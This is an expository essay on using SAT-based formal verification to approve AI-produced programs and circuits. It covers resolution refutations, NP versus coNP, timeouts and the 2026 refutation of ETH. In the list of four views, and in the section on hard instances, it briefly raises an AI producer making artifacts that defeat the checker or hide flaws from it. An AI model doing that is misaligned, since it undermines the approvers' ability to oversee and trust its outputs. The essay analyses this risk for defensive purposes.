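# Does worst-case hardness matter when approving AI outputs?

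## Approving an artifact as a claim that no flaw exists

Formal verification means proving that a program or circuit behaves as required, rather than just testing it on a few runs. It is an established industrial practice. *Boolean Satisfiability* (Malik and Zhang, 2009) described commercial chip-design tools that depended on it, as well as its use in checking microprocessors and device drivers. The same methods apply to programs written by AI systems, where they are especially attractive because the person deciding whether to run the program did not write it and may not understand it.

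An *artifact* is a program, circuit, proof or plan submitted for approval. The *producer* is the AI system that made it, or the training process behind that system. The *approver* is whoever decides whether to accept it, and the *checker* is the procedure the approver runs before deciding. A *specification* is a precise statement of what the artifact must always or never do. A *flaw* is an input or run on which the artifact breaks its specification.

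To reject an artifact, the approver needs only one flaw, and anyone who doubts it can run the artifact on that input and watch it fail. Approving the artifact means claiming that it has no flaw on any input. Testing does not establish this. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs, about 3.4 × 10^38. A machine that had run a billion tests a second since the Big Bang would have covered roughly a trillionth of them, and the function could still fail on a single untested pair.

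So the approver needs an argument that covers all the inputs without checking each one. Approvers usually get one by turning the question into a formula.

### From artifact to formula

Each variable in these formulas is either 1 (true) or 0 (false). A *literal* is a variable x or its negation ¬x. A *clause* joins literals with "or" (∨), so it holds when at least one of them is true. Most solvers accept formulas written as clauses joined by "and" (∧), and such a formula holds when all its clauses do. An assignment of values that makes the formula hold is a *satisfying assignment*.

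SAT, short for satisfiability, is the problem of deciding whether a formula has a satisfying assignment. UNSAT is the same problem with the answers swapped: is it true that no assignment works? Malik and Zhang give a tiny unsatisfiable formula:

(¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂) ∧ (x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (x₁ ∨ ¬x₂)

Two variables allow four assignments, and each clause rules out exactly one of them, so nothing remains.

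Suppose two reviewers vote on a request, and their votes are the bits a and b, with 1 for yes. A third bit, s, selects whose vote counts. An AI system submits an artifact, which is a function that returns a when s is 1 and b when s is 0. The specification requires the function to return 1 whenever both reviewers vote yes.

Let y be the function's output. A flaw is a choice of s, a and b for which a = b = 1 and y = 0. Seven clauses encode this condition.

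| No. | Clause | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (¬s ∨ ¬a ∨ y) | s = 1 and a = 1, but output 0 |
| 2 | (¬s ∨ a ∨ ¬y) | s = 1 and a = 0, but output 1 |
| 3 | (s ∨ ¬b ∨ y) | s = 0 and b = 1, but output 0 |
| 4 | (s ∨ b ∨ ¬y) | s = 0 and b = 0, but output 1 |
| 5 | (a) | first reviewer votes no |
| 6 | (b) | second reviewer votes no |
| 7 | (¬y) | output 1 |

Clauses 1 to 4 describe the artifact. They hold exactly when y is the value the function returns. Clauses 5 to 7 describe a violation of the specification. An assignment that satisfies all seven clauses is therefore a flaw, and every flaw gives such an assignment, so the formula is satisfiable exactly when the artifact has a flaw. A specific question of this kind given to a checker is called an *instance*.

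Suppose the producer had mistakenly submitted a function that ignores b and returns 1 only when s and a are both 1. The clauses for the artifact would change, and the new formula would be satisfied by s = 0, a = 1, b = 1, y = 0. This assignment describes a case where the function fails: both reviewers vote yes and the second one's vote is supposed to count, but the function returns no.

To translate a circuit into a formula, one can introduce a new variable for the output of every gate, as y stands for the output here. Malik and Zhang note that the formula then grows only in proportion to the circuit. The specification can be an older, trusted circuit that the new one must match, instead of a rule like the one about the reviewers. If f₁ and f₂ are the formulas for the two outputs, the circuits agree on every input exactly when (f₁ ∧ ¬f₂) ∨ (¬f₁ ∧ f₂) is unsatisfiable.

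### Refuting the formula

For the correct version of the voting function the approver wants a *refutation*, a proof that the seven clauses have no satisfying assignment. One rule is enough to build it. The *resolution rule* takes two clauses, one containing a variable x and the other containing ¬x, and produces a new clause from everything else in them:

from (C ∨ x) and (D ∨ ¬x), derive (C ∨ D).

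The variable x is the *pivot*. The step is safe because any assignment that satisfies the two old clauses also satisfies the new one, (C ∨ D). If x is 0, C must hold to satisfy the first clause, and if x is 1, D must hold to satisfy the second. A refutation is a chain of such steps that ends in the empty clause, which no assignment can satisfy because it has no literals.

| No. | From | Pivot | New clause |
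|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 and 5 | a | (¬s ∨ y) |
| 9 | 8 and 7 | y | (¬s) |
| 10 | 3 and 6 | b | (s ∨ y) |
| 11 | 10 and 7 | y | (s) |
| 12 | 9 and 11 | s | empty |

A flaw would require s to be both 0 (clause 9) and 1 (clause 11), so no flaw exists. The proof does not use clauses 2 and 4, because they concern outputs of 1 and only an output of 0 violates the specification. The four-clause formula from Malik and Zhang can be refuted in three steps, by deriving (x₂), deriving (¬x₂), and resolving the two to reach a contradiction.

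With three input bits, a table of all eight cases would have worked just as well. But if the function had a thousand more inputs that did not affect y, the table would be 2^1000 times as large, while the refutation would still take five steps. A universal claim about an artifact can therefore have a short proof, though this example doesn't show that every such claim has one.

### Certificates, NP and coNP

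A *certificate* is a piece of evidence that a fast procedure can check. In complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, a procedure is fast if it runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of its input. The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. NP contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*.

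In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. No known method is significantly faster than trying every group of 300. But a computer can check a proposed list of 300 names almost instantly by looking up all 44,850 pairs. A list that passes is a certificate for the answer "yes".

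If a network contains no group of 300 mutual friends, there is no list to show, and it is far from obvious what else would convince a sceptic, short of a record of the whole failed search. The class coNP contains the problems whose "no" answers have short certificates. "Is this network free of any group of 300 mutual friends?" is in coNP because a list of 300 mutual friends is a certificate that the answer is no.

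SAT is in NP, with a satisfying assignment as the certificate. It is also *NP-complete*, meaning that every other problem in NP translates into it in polynomial time. Likewise, UNSAT is coNP-complete. Asking whether an artifact has a flaw is like SAT, but approval depends on whether the artifact has no flaws, which is a question like UNSAT.

Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow gave the standard formulation of the problem of short proofs, which *The Weak Rank Principle* (2026) restates. A *proof system* is a procedure that checks a purported proof of a formula in time polynomial in their combined length. It must accept some proof of every formula that holds under all assignments, and no proof of any other formula. Resolution fits this definition because refuting ¬F proves F. The definition doesn't limit the length of proofs, and *Many Proof Complexity Generators Inside One Demi-Bits Generator*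 (2026) points out that a proof may be longer than its formula by more than any polynomial factor.

Cook and Reckhow proved that some proof system has polynomial-length proofs of unsatisfiability for all unsatisfiable formulas if and only if NP = coNP. If such a system exists, its proofs are short certificates for UNSAT, so UNSAT is in NP. Every other problem in coNP reduces to UNSAT, so it is in NP too. Conversely, if NP = coNP, then UNSAT has short certificates, and the procedure that checks them is such a proof system.

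Resolution does not have short refutations for every unsatisfiable formula. The pigeonhole principle is the fact that n + 1 pigeons cannot occupy n holes with one pigeon to a hole. A person can prove this in a sentence by counting, but when it is expressed as an unsatisfiable formula, the resolution refutations grow exponentially with n. It is still unknown whether some other proof system has short refutations for every unsatisfiable formula.

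Whether NP equals coNP was still open at the start of December 2026. A proof that NP ≠ coNP would also prove P ≠ NP, because if P equalled NP, a fast algorithm for SAT would also solve UNSAT once its answer was flipped. Fortnow's post of 3 December treats P versus NP as unsettled and far from a solution. In *Efficient Adversaries*, Khaniki, Pich and Sokolov (2026) describe a programme that tries to separate NP from coNP by showing that stronger and stronger proof systems need long proofs, and they report that existing results reach only very weak systems. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Fortnow explained in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) why this leaves P versus NP open. The question also survives the refutation a month earlier of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about the running time of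 SAT algorithms, which he covered in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

Most researchers expect P ≠ NP, and Fortnow firmly agrees. An approver should not count on every flawless artifact having a short proof that it is flawless.

### Systems that run for many steps

Unlike the voting function, which returns an output and stops, a controller or a processor keeps running, and its flaws are sequences of events. *Bounded model checking* reduces this to the voting function's case by fixing a number of steps K and making a copy of the system's variables for each moment from 0 to K.

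The formula has three parts. The first describes the permitted starting states, using the variables for moment 0. The second describes one step of the system and appears K times, linking moment 0 to moment 1, moment 1 to moment 2 and so on. The third requires a forbidden state at one of the moments. In symbols,

I(z₀) ∧ T(z₀, z₁) ∧ … ∧ T(z_{K−1}, z_K) ∧ (B(z₀) ∨ … ∨ B(z_K)),

where z_i is the state at moment i, I marks the starting states, T the allowed steps and B the forbidden states. A satisfying assignment spells out a run of the system that reaches a forbidden state within K steps. A refutation proves that no such run exists.

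That proof covers only the first K steps. Suppose a three-bit counter starts at 0, adds one at each step and must never reach 7. The formula is unsatisfiable for K = 6 and satisfiable for K = 7, so an approver who stopped at 6 would have a correct proof about a system that fails one step later. Malik and Zhang observe that engineers often accept the bound anyway. "Every request eventually gets a response" has no tractable translation into this kind of logic, but "every request gets a response within K clock cycles" is easy to translate and often good enough.

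The choice of K also determines the size of the instance. In *Understanding CDCL Solvers via Scalability Studies and Proofdoors*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) unrolled 766 problems from a hardware model-checking benchmark for every K from 1 to 100, producing 76,600 formulas. They ran these through a solver based on conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL), the search method of most modern SAT solvers. Solving time rose in proportion to K in some families and exponentially in others, and no obvious feature of the formulas' form distinguished the two groups.

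### Flaw, proof or timeout

A check can end in three ways. The checker may return a flaw, in the form of a satisfying assignment, which the approver can confirm by running the artifact. It may return a proof that no flaw exists, which a separate, much simpler program can verify line by line. Or it may reach its time limit, and this *timeout* shows only that one search with one budget found neither a flaw nor a proof.

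A checker is *sound* if its answers are right: whenever it reports a flaw the flaw is real, and whenever it reports a proof there is no flaw. Soundness has to cover the translation as well as the search. If the clauses describe a slightly different function from the one that will actually run, a flawless refutation of them is worth nothing. (A sound *artifact* is simply one without a flaw.)

A checker is *complete* if, given enough time and memory, it settles every instance. Some useful checkers are incomplete. Malik and Zhang describe local search, which starts from a random assignment and keeps flipping variables to satisfy more clauses. It is surprisingly good at finding satisfying assignments for some kinds of formula, but it can never establish that none exists, so an approver could use it to reject artifacts but not to approve them. CDCL solvers are complete in principle, but no existing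 general SAT solver is complete under a deadline, so the approver needs a rule for what to do when the deadline passes.

### Two kinds of hard instance

Every timeout looks the same to the approver, but it results from one of two quite different situations. Arguments about "hard instances" often confuse the two.

In one case, the artifact is sound and the formula is unsatisfiable, but the checker has not found a proof. Perhaps no short refutation exists in the system the checker uses, as with the pigeonhole formulas, or perhaps one exists and the search misses it, which can happen even with resolution. Albert Atserias and Moritz Müller proved the central result in 2019, as Arteche, de Rezende and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Proof Analysis Problem for Constant-Depth Frege*: unless P = NP, no algorithm can find a resolution refutation in time polynomial in s whenever one of size s exists.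 This limits search at least in the worst case, but a producer that already has a short proof can submit it with the artifact.

In the other situation, the artifact is flawed and the checker has not found the flaw. The formula is satisfiable and always has a short certificate, no longer than an input and a record of the artifact's run on it. The only difficulty is finding that certificate. For example, a program might work on every pair of whole numbers except when both are greater than 1 and their product is one particular 600-digit number. If that number is the product of two large primes, the program has a flaw, and multiplying the primes confirms it. Finding the flaw means factoring the number, and online encryption depends on that being hard.

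NP versus coNP matters only for a sound artifact, because it is about whether a proof of manageable length exists. P versus NP matters for both sound and flawed artifacts, because it is about how hard it is to find the proof or the flaw. If P = NP, approvers could find a flaw by using a fast satisfiability test to fix one variable at a time, which takes n tests for n variables. If NP = coNP but P ≠ NP, which is also possible, every sound artifact would have a short proof, but approvers might have no quick way to find it.

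An approver that rejects every artifact whose check times out loses sound artifacts whose proofs it could not find, while one that approves them accepts flawed ones. Evidence that unsatisfiable formulas are hard to refute is relevant to the loss of sound artifacts, but we can infer little from it alone about how easily a flaw could stay hidden.

### Four views

None of this shows how often an approver would meet a hard instance of either kind. Fortnow remarks that SAT solvers could work well on the problems people care about even if P ≠ NP, and Malik and Zhang attribute the solvers' success to "the non-adversarial nature of practical instances". There are four main positions in the dispute over whether artifacts made by AI systems share that nature.

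- Practical instances are easy: real designs have structure that solvers exploit, so the worst case describes formulas that an approver will hardly ever see.
- Hard instances are ordinary: formulas drawn at random from simple distributions can be unsatisfiable and very hard to refute, so hardness does not require a rare or contrived construction.
- The producer chooses the instance: an AI system, or the training that shapes it, may arrive at artifacts that defeat the checker, so the record on human designs is a poor guide.
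- The approver can refuse what it cannot check: if only artifacts with a checkable proof get through, hardness costs the approver useful artifacts but does not make it accept flawed ones.

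## What worst-case theorems say about a particular instance

All four views start from the theorem that approval is coNP-hard, but they differ on how much it implies about the formulas an approver has to check in practice.

A problem is *coNP-hard* if every problem in coNP translates into it in polynomial time. We can translate UNSAT, the problem of deciding whether a formula is unsatisfiable, into approval. For any formula F, we can write a program that reads an assignment and returns 1 if F holds under it and 0 otherwise, and specify that the program must never return 1. The program has no flaw exactly when F is unsatisfiable, so an approver who could settle every artifact quickly could also settle UNSAT quickly, and P would equal NP.

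Written out in full, the theorem is this:

If P ≠ NP, then for every checker A that always answers correctly and every polynomial p, A takes more than p(|F|) steps on infinitely many instances F, where |F| is the size of F.

The "infinitely many" follows because, if A were slow on only finitely many instances, one could store their answers in a table, look there first, and have a checker that was fast on every instance.

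The theorem assumes that P ≠ NP, which nobody has proved. Most researchers expect it to be true, so this is the least important of the theorem's limits. The others would remain even if P ≠ NP were proved.

A worst-case theorem concerns how running time grows with input size. On a formula with n variables, one checker might take 2^(n/1000) steps and another n^10. At 10,000 variables, the exponential checker needs about a thousand steps and the polynomial one needs 10^40. The exponential checker becomes slower only above about 174,000 variables, where both need more than 10^52 steps and neither is usable.

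The order of the quantifiers matters more. The theorem fixes the checker first, and the hard instances depend on that checker. No formula is hard for every checker. For example, a program that ignores its input and prints "unsatisfiable" is immediately right about the seven clauses for the voting function. To get a checker that is right about everything else as well, add one line to A that prints the stored answer for this formula and otherwise runs A. The same is true of a formula whose status nobody knows, because either the program that prints "satisfiable" or the one that prints "unsatisfiable" answers it correctly and instantly.

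An approver can't use this without knowing which of the two programs to trust. Knowing that requires evidence, and the amount required is well defined even for a single formula. For example, the shortest resolution refutation of a given pigeonhole formula has a definite length. If that length is astronomical, every checker that reasons only by resolution will fail on that formula, whether or not P equals NP. But this limit applies only to that formula and that proof system, and a checker that can count may refute the same formula easily. The coNP-hardness of approval doesn't establish such a length for any individual formula.

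The theorem also doesn't establish how common hard instances are. It would hold whether they made up a tiny fraction of real artifacts or most of them. The translation above produces programs that evaluate arbitrary formulas, which people rarely ask an AI system to write.

If P ≠ NP, the theorem implies that no checker can settle every artifact within a polynomial time limit. This matters most when someone picks the artifact after seeing the checker, because the theorem also starts with a fixed checker and then establishes that there is some artifact it can't settle in time. That is why the theorem appeals to people who worry about the producer's choices.

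### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

If P ≠ NP, no algorithm solves SAT in polynomial time, but one might still solve it in n^(log₂ n) steps, where n is the number of variables. For a thousand variables, that is about 10^30 steps, compared with 10^301 for trying every assignment. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed a stronger assumption, the *Exponential Time Hypothesis* (ETH), about 3-SAT. This is the version of SAT in which each clause has at most three literals. Under ETH, there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs 2^(cn) steps in the worst case.

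ETH allowed for algorithms faster than trying all 2^n assignments. Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, describes a branching algorithm that Monien and Speckenmeyer published in 1985. Its running time grows as φ^n, where φ ≈ 1.618 is the golden ratio. For 100 variables, that reduces about 10^30 steps to about 10^21. The growth is still exponential, and ETH was the belief that no algorithm could avoid this.

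Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) write in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that hundreds if not thousands of lower bounds rest on ETH. A stronger version, SETH, holds that the savings over 2^n shrink to nothing as clauses get longer. In Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Lance Fortnow listed SETH among the assumptions that researchers could not be completely confident in, but thought it unlikely that anyone would disprove them soon.

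In October 2026 models from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted ETH, and SETH with it. For every fixed clause length k, their algorithms decide k-SAT, and even count the satisfying assignments, in time

2^O(n log log n / √(log n)).

The fraction log log n / √(log n) tends to zero, so for any positive constant c, the exponent eventually drops below cn. OpenAI also released a proof of a slightly weaker bound that still refutes ETH, written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Within days, people had written simpler proofs. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an elementary, self-contained 18-page proof in November.

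### How the algorithm gets below exponential

Counting a formula's satisfying assignments is easier when the formula splits into independent parts. If 100 variables form two groups of 50 and no clause contains variables from both, you can count each group's satisfying assignments separately and multiply. That takes 2 × 2^50 trials instead of 2^100. Hard formulas don't split this way because their clauses tie all the variables together. OpenAI's idea was to deform the formula until it splits, then work back to the original count.

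Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, explain it with three variables and two clauses:

(x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (x₂ ∨ x₃)

Five of the eight assignments satisfy this formula: the four with x₂ = 1, and the one with x₂ = 0 and x₁ = x₃ = 1. The clauses share x₂, so the formula does not split into independent parts.

Give each clause a score of 1 when it holds and 0 when it fails. For x₂ ∨ x₃ the score is 1 − (1 − x₂)(1 − x₃). Multiply the two scores and add up the products over all eight assignments, and the total is the count, 5. Now introduce a number T and, in the second clause only, replace x₂ with the blend (1 − T)x₂ + Tx₃. When x₃ = 1 the second clause still scores 1, and the three ways to satisfy the first clause contribute 3. When x₃ = 0 its score is (1 − T)x₂, and the two assignments with x₂ = 1 contribute 2(1 − T). The total is

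3 + 2(1 − T) = 5 − 2T.

At T = 0, this is the true count. At T = 1, the second clause becomes x₃ ∨ x₃ and no longer contains x₂, so the formula splits into a part on x₁ and x₂ with three solutions and a part on x₃ with one. The total at T = 1 is therefore 3 × 1 = 3, which requires only two small counts. The total is linear in T with slope −2, so its value at T = 0 is 3 + 2 = 5.

With n variables, the line becomes a polynomial of high degree, and the algorithm needs its value and several rates of change at a number of split points. The rates of change take a lot of computation. Even in the small example, the slope depends on x₃ − x₂, which links the two groups again. When a formula has many links between groups, no single value of T removes them all, so the groups also share summaries, such as how many of a group's variables are 1, and the algorithm tries every combination of these summaries.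 OpenAI's construction keeps the total work well below 2^n while each group becomes a smaller fraction of the variables. An appendix to its paper proves the best bound with a different method, which combines tables of numbers along a network.

### Where the savings begin

The exponent in the bound is at most C · n log log n / √(log n) for some constant C that OpenAI's paper does not state. Dias and Lima calculated, for several values of C, how many variables a formula needs before this bound falls below 2^n, the bound for trying every assignment. Formulas of bounded *clause density*, the number of clauses divided by the number of variables, have a somewhat better bound.

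| C | Variables needed, any formula | Variables needed, bounded clause density |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 10^32 | about 50 |
| 3 | 10^126 | 10^3.9 |
| 5 | 10^556 | 10^10.9 |
| 10 | 10^3,517 | 10^43 |
| 20 | 10^20,035 | 10^174 |
| 50 | 10^181,956 | 10^1,086 |

Even the top row makes the algorithm look better than it is. With C = 1 and a million variables, the general bound is about 2^(0.71n), slightly worse than the 2^(0.69n) bound for the 1985 algorithm for deciding 3-SAT.

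Dias and Lima traced the real constant through the proof for random 3-SAT formulas with 4.26 clauses per variable and got about 600,000, far more than 1. For formulas of bounded density in general, the proof doesn't guarantee any gain over brute force until the total number of variables and clauses takes more than a billion binary digits to write down. No computer could hold a formula that large.

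In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider examined what the algorithm does, rather than its proven bound, and showed that it does no better than the proof guarantees on any formula anyone could store. The algorithm tries every assignment on inputs with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 decimal digits. The version in the main text of OpenAI's paper tries every assignment up to about 2^(10^10) variables.

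Anthropic's algorithm has the same problem. In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) computed its crossover points, the formula sizes at which its bound overtakes the best earlier algorithms. For counting solutions of formulas with one clause per variable, the crossover was at about 2^33858 clauses, which he lowered to about 2^420. His paper is dated only four days after Anthropic's, so such a large improvement is a reason not to treat any of these figures as final. But he also proved that no algorithm in a broad class containing Anthropic's can give a gain on general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables, however its constants are tuned. OpenAI's algorithm falls outside that class, though Majdoddin estimates that its crossover points are even larger. Both companies' papers state that the algorithms are not meant to be run.

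So a central belief about worst-case complexity turned out to be false, but no approver's check became faster. Something similar happened in other fields that rely on the same counting problem. For example, simulating a quantum computer on an ordinary one reduces to counting 3-SAT solutions, yet *Implications of Sub-Exponential Counting for Quantum Advantage* (2026) concludes that the prospects for quantum advantage have probably not changed much.

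This should make one wary of inferences in either direction. Someone who knew only that 3-SAT had become subexponential might have expected solvers to improve, and would have been wrong by tens of thousands of orders of magnitude in formula size. The opposite inference, from "no polynomial algorithm exists" to "this circuit will be hard to check", is unsound for the same reason. Solvers already handled many large industrial formulas while almost everyone believed ETH. Predicting how a check will go requires information about the formula and the checker that the growth rate leaves out.

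### What still stands

The new algorithms also don't give subexponential running times for every NP-complete problem. Fortnow pointed out on Computational Complexity that they give nothing new for the Traveling Salesman problem, because translating it into 3-SAT adds too many variables. The same problem can arise when approving AI outputs. A circuit with 100 input bits and a million gates has 2^100 possible inputs, but its formula has about a million variables, one for each gate. An algorithm that is subexponential in the number of variables can easily be slower than trying all the inputs.

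Of the hypotheses that survive, the closest to ETH is the *Satisfiability Hypothesis* (SH), which Stearns and Hunt proposed in 1990, before ETH. Under SH, no algorithm solves SAT on formulas of length L in 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps, for any fixed ε > 0. The new running time does not contradict SH, because its exponent is n divided by something that grows more slowly than any power of n. For large enough n, the exponent therefore exceeds n^0.99, n^0.999 and so on.

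After ETH was disproved, several researchers proposed a "Weak ETH", which makes the corresponding claim for 3-SAT in terms of the number of variables n instead of the length L. Brunner and colleagues proved it equivalent to SH. They add gate variables to turn any formula into a 3-SAT formula of proportional length, and then split formulas with many clauses into a manageable number of sparser ones, whose length is close to their number of variables.

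Each hypothesis in this table implies the ones below it.

| Hypothesis | What it excludes | Status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SETH | k-SAT in 2^((1−ε)n) steps for all k, with one fixed ε > 0 | False |
| ETH | 3-SAT in 2^(εn) steps for every ε > 0 | False |
| SH, or Weak ETH | SAT in 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps for some fixed ε > 0 | Open |
| P ≠ NP | SAT in L^c steps for some fixed c | Open |

If SH is true, most of the old lower bounds still hold in a slightly weaker form. For 3-SAT formulas that can be drawn in the plane without crossings, ETH ruled out a running time of 2^o(√n), and SH still rules out 2^O(n^(1/2−ε)) for every fixed ε > 0. The original, stronger bounds could also still be true, since, as Fortnow noted on Computational Complexity, the failure of ETH and SETH does not make their implications false.

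The fall of ETH does weaken one common argument for P ≠ NP. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Bill Gasarch published his reasons for believing P ≠ NP, which he had drafted two years earlier. One was that many people had looked for a fast SAT algorithm and failed, but until October people could have said the same about attempts to refute ETH. He gave more weight to the fact that a polynomial algorithm for SAT would yield one for every problem in NP. That argument gave less support to ETH, as the Traveling Salesman problem shows.

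If someone proves that P ≠ NP, every formula that a solver can settle today will remain just as easy to settle. A proof that P = NP could transform the approval of AI outputs, but only if it came with an algorithm whose exponent and constants were small enough to make it practical.

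## The view that practical instances are easy

People who build SAT solvers and run them on real designs often consider the worst-case theorems irrelevant. Lipton (2009), in *SAT Solvers*, reported that Edmund Clarke, who had won a Turing Award for his work on model checking, and others expressed a bold version of this view at a design automation workshop. They said that solvers easily handle all the SAT instances that arise naturally in practice.

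Moshe Vardi made a more careful case in an editor's letter in Communications of the ACM (2014). He wrote that solvers "routinely solve industrial SAT instances with millions of variables" and that worst-case analysis explains very little about how algorithms behave on real instances. Theorists had proved that existing solvers must take exponential time on certain families of formulas, but practitioners were unconcerned and kept solving very large formulas.

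In 2009, Malik and Zhang considered formulas with a million variables within reach. Such a formula has 2^1,000,000 assignments, but they estimated that a solver can visit only about a billion points of the search tree in a day, so it has to rule out nearly all the assignments without checking them individually. CDCL does this by deriving a constraint from each failed attempt that rules out other assignments that would fail for the same reason.

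### How a CDCL solver works

The older method, which dates from 1962, guesses a value for one variable, follows the consequences, and backs up to try the other value when it hits a contradiction. CDCL adds an analysis of each contradiction. Here is a run on a formula with five variables:

| No. | Clause |
|---|---|
| 1 | (¬p ∨ ¬r ∨ u) |
| 2 | (¬r ∨ ¬u ∨ v) |
| 3 | (¬u ∨ ¬v) |
| 4 | (r ∨ u) |
| 5 | (r ∨ v) |
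| 6 | (p ∨ u) |
| 7 | (q ∨ u) |

The solver starts with a guess, or *decision*, that p = 1. It then looks for clauses in which every literal but one is false, because the remaining literal must be true. There are none yet, so it decides q = 1, which also forces nothing, and then r = 1. Now clause 1 forces u = 1, and clause 2 forces v = 1. Following forced values is called *propagation*, and it takes up most of a solver's time. Clause 3 doesn't allow u and v to both be 1, so the solver has reached a *conflict*.

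The older method would now flip r and continue. A CDCL solver first works out what caused the conflict by tracing the forced values back from the violated clause. Clause 2 forced v, so the solver resolves clauses 3 and 2 on v and gets (¬r ∨ ¬u). Clause 1 forced u, so it resolves the result with clause 1 and gets (¬p ∨ ¬r). It stops here because r is the only variable in this clause whose value dates from the latest decision. The solver adds (¬p ∨ ¬r) to the formula as a *learned clause*. It will never again try p = 1 together with r = 1, whatever the values of the other variables.

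The learned clause doesn't contain q, so the guess about q didn't contribute to the conflict. The solver therefore *jumps back* past that guess to the point where it had decided only p = 1. The learned clause then forces r = 0, clause 4 forces u = 1, clause 5 forces v = 1, and clause 3 fails again. Tracing this conflict back through clauses 5 and 4 gives a new learned clause, (r).

Since r must be 1 under every assignment, the solver drops all its guesses and sets r = 1 permanently. The first learned clause then forces p = 0, clause 6 forces u = 1, clause 2 forces v = 1, and clause 3 fails for the third time. The solver has no guesses left to undo, so it has ruled out all 32 assignments after only three conflicts, and the formula is unsatisfiable.

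On larger formulas, a solver also *restarts* from time to time. It drops its current guesses but keeps the learned clauses, in case its early guesses led it to an unpromising part of the search. It deletes learned clauses that look useless, because millions of them would fill the memory. *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* (Fichte, Le Berre and colleagues, 2023) credits much of the breakthrough around 2000 to two solvers, GRASP and Chaff. GRASP introduced conflict analysis, and Chaff sped up propagation and concentrated its guesses on variables from recent conflicts.

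### Why a fast run means a short proof

The solver in the example derived its learned clauses by resolution, and the last conflict can be traced back in the same way. Written out in order, the steps form a refutation:

| No. | From | Pivot | New clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 and 2 | v | (¬r ∨ ¬u) |
| 9 | 8 and 1 | u | (¬p ∨ ¬r), learned |
| 10 | 3 and 5 | v | (r ∨ ¬u) |
| 11 | 10 and 4 | u | (r), learned |
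| 12 | 8 and 6 | u | (p ∨ ¬r) |
| 13 | 12 and 9 | p | (¬r) |
| 14 | 13 and 11 | r | empty |

Each resolution step removes one value that propagation had forced, so the proof can't have many more steps than the run. A CDCL solver that finishes quickly on an unsatisfiable formula has therefore found a short refutation. If every resolution refutation of a formula is enormous, as for the pigeonhole formulas, no choice of guesses or restarts can make plain CDCL fast.

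Clause 8 appears twice in the table as a premise. The older method corresponds to proofs that derive a clause again each time they use it, and Fichte and colleagues note that these can be exponentially longer than proofs that reuse clauses. Modern solvers also simplify formulas with techniques that go beyond resolution, so they record their proofs in richer formats that cover these steps. "Short" is also a relative term, since the proof that settled a long-open question about Pythagorean triples took up about 200 terabytes, though a computer could still check it.

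This makes the industrial record more informative than a list of running times. Each time a solver quickly refutes the formula for a real design, we learn that the design has a manageable proof of soundness. We learn less from a fast run on a satisfiable formula, because the solver may have guessed well.

A commenter on Lipton's post gave a reason to expect short proofs. Programmers usually have a simple argument for why their program works, and people can't keep track of a hundred cases, so the argument probably splits into a few easy ones. Paul Beame, a complexity theorist who helped Lipton with the post, added that correct systems are commonly easy to verify and that buggy ones cause the real difficulty. If that is right, a timeout is some evidence of a flaw. But both remarks are about designs that a person understood or thought they understood.

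### Thirty years of solvers on the same machines

*SAT Solvers* (Marques-Silva and Lynce, 2014) reports that until the mid-1990s solvers could manage a few tens of variables and hundreds of clauses. By 2014 they could solve practical instances with hundreds of thousands of variables and millions of clauses. Computers also became much faster over that period, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from better solvers.

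For *The SAT Museum* (2023), Biere, Fleury and colleagues removed this complication by repairing the source code of old solvers and running them against new ones on identical hardware, with 5,000 seconds for each problem. *The Art of Igniting the SAT Revolution* (2023), their talk on the same project, gave separate counts for satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas, and the unsatisfiable count is the one that matters for approval.

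| Solver | Satisfiable, 2022 set | Unsatisfiable, 2022 set | Total of 400, 2022 set | Total of 300, 2011 set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRASP, 1997 | 6 | 1 | 7 | 35 |
| Chaff, 2001 | 26 | 21 | 47 | 103 |
| MiniSat, 2006 | 64 | 83 | 147 | 159 |
| Glucose, 2012 | 88 | 113 | 201 | 213 |
| MapleCOMSPS, 2016 | 109 | 128 | 237 | 217 |
| Kissat, 2020 | 133 | 143 | 276 | 242 |
| Kissat-MAB, 2021 | 138 | 146 | 284 | 245 |

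The increase in unsatisfiable formulas solved, from 1 to 146, is the best evidence here for the view that practical instances are easy. Lucky guesses can't explain it, because an unsatisfiable formula has no satisfying assignment to guess. The table also contains evidence against Clarke's version of the claim, since the best solver failed on 116 of the 400 problems. No solver in the study solved more than 80 of the 100 problems from the 2002 competition, even with two decades of later ideas.

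Biere and colleagues acknowledge that they all have a stake in the competitions, as organisers or participants, and that developers tune new solvers on old competition problems. The 2022 winner beat the 2021 winner by 290 to 284 on the 2021 problems, which the newer solver's developers could have used for tuning, but lost by 281 to 284 on the 2022 problems, which neither team had seen. Tuning may explain a gap of that size, but it can't explain the difference between 7 and 284.

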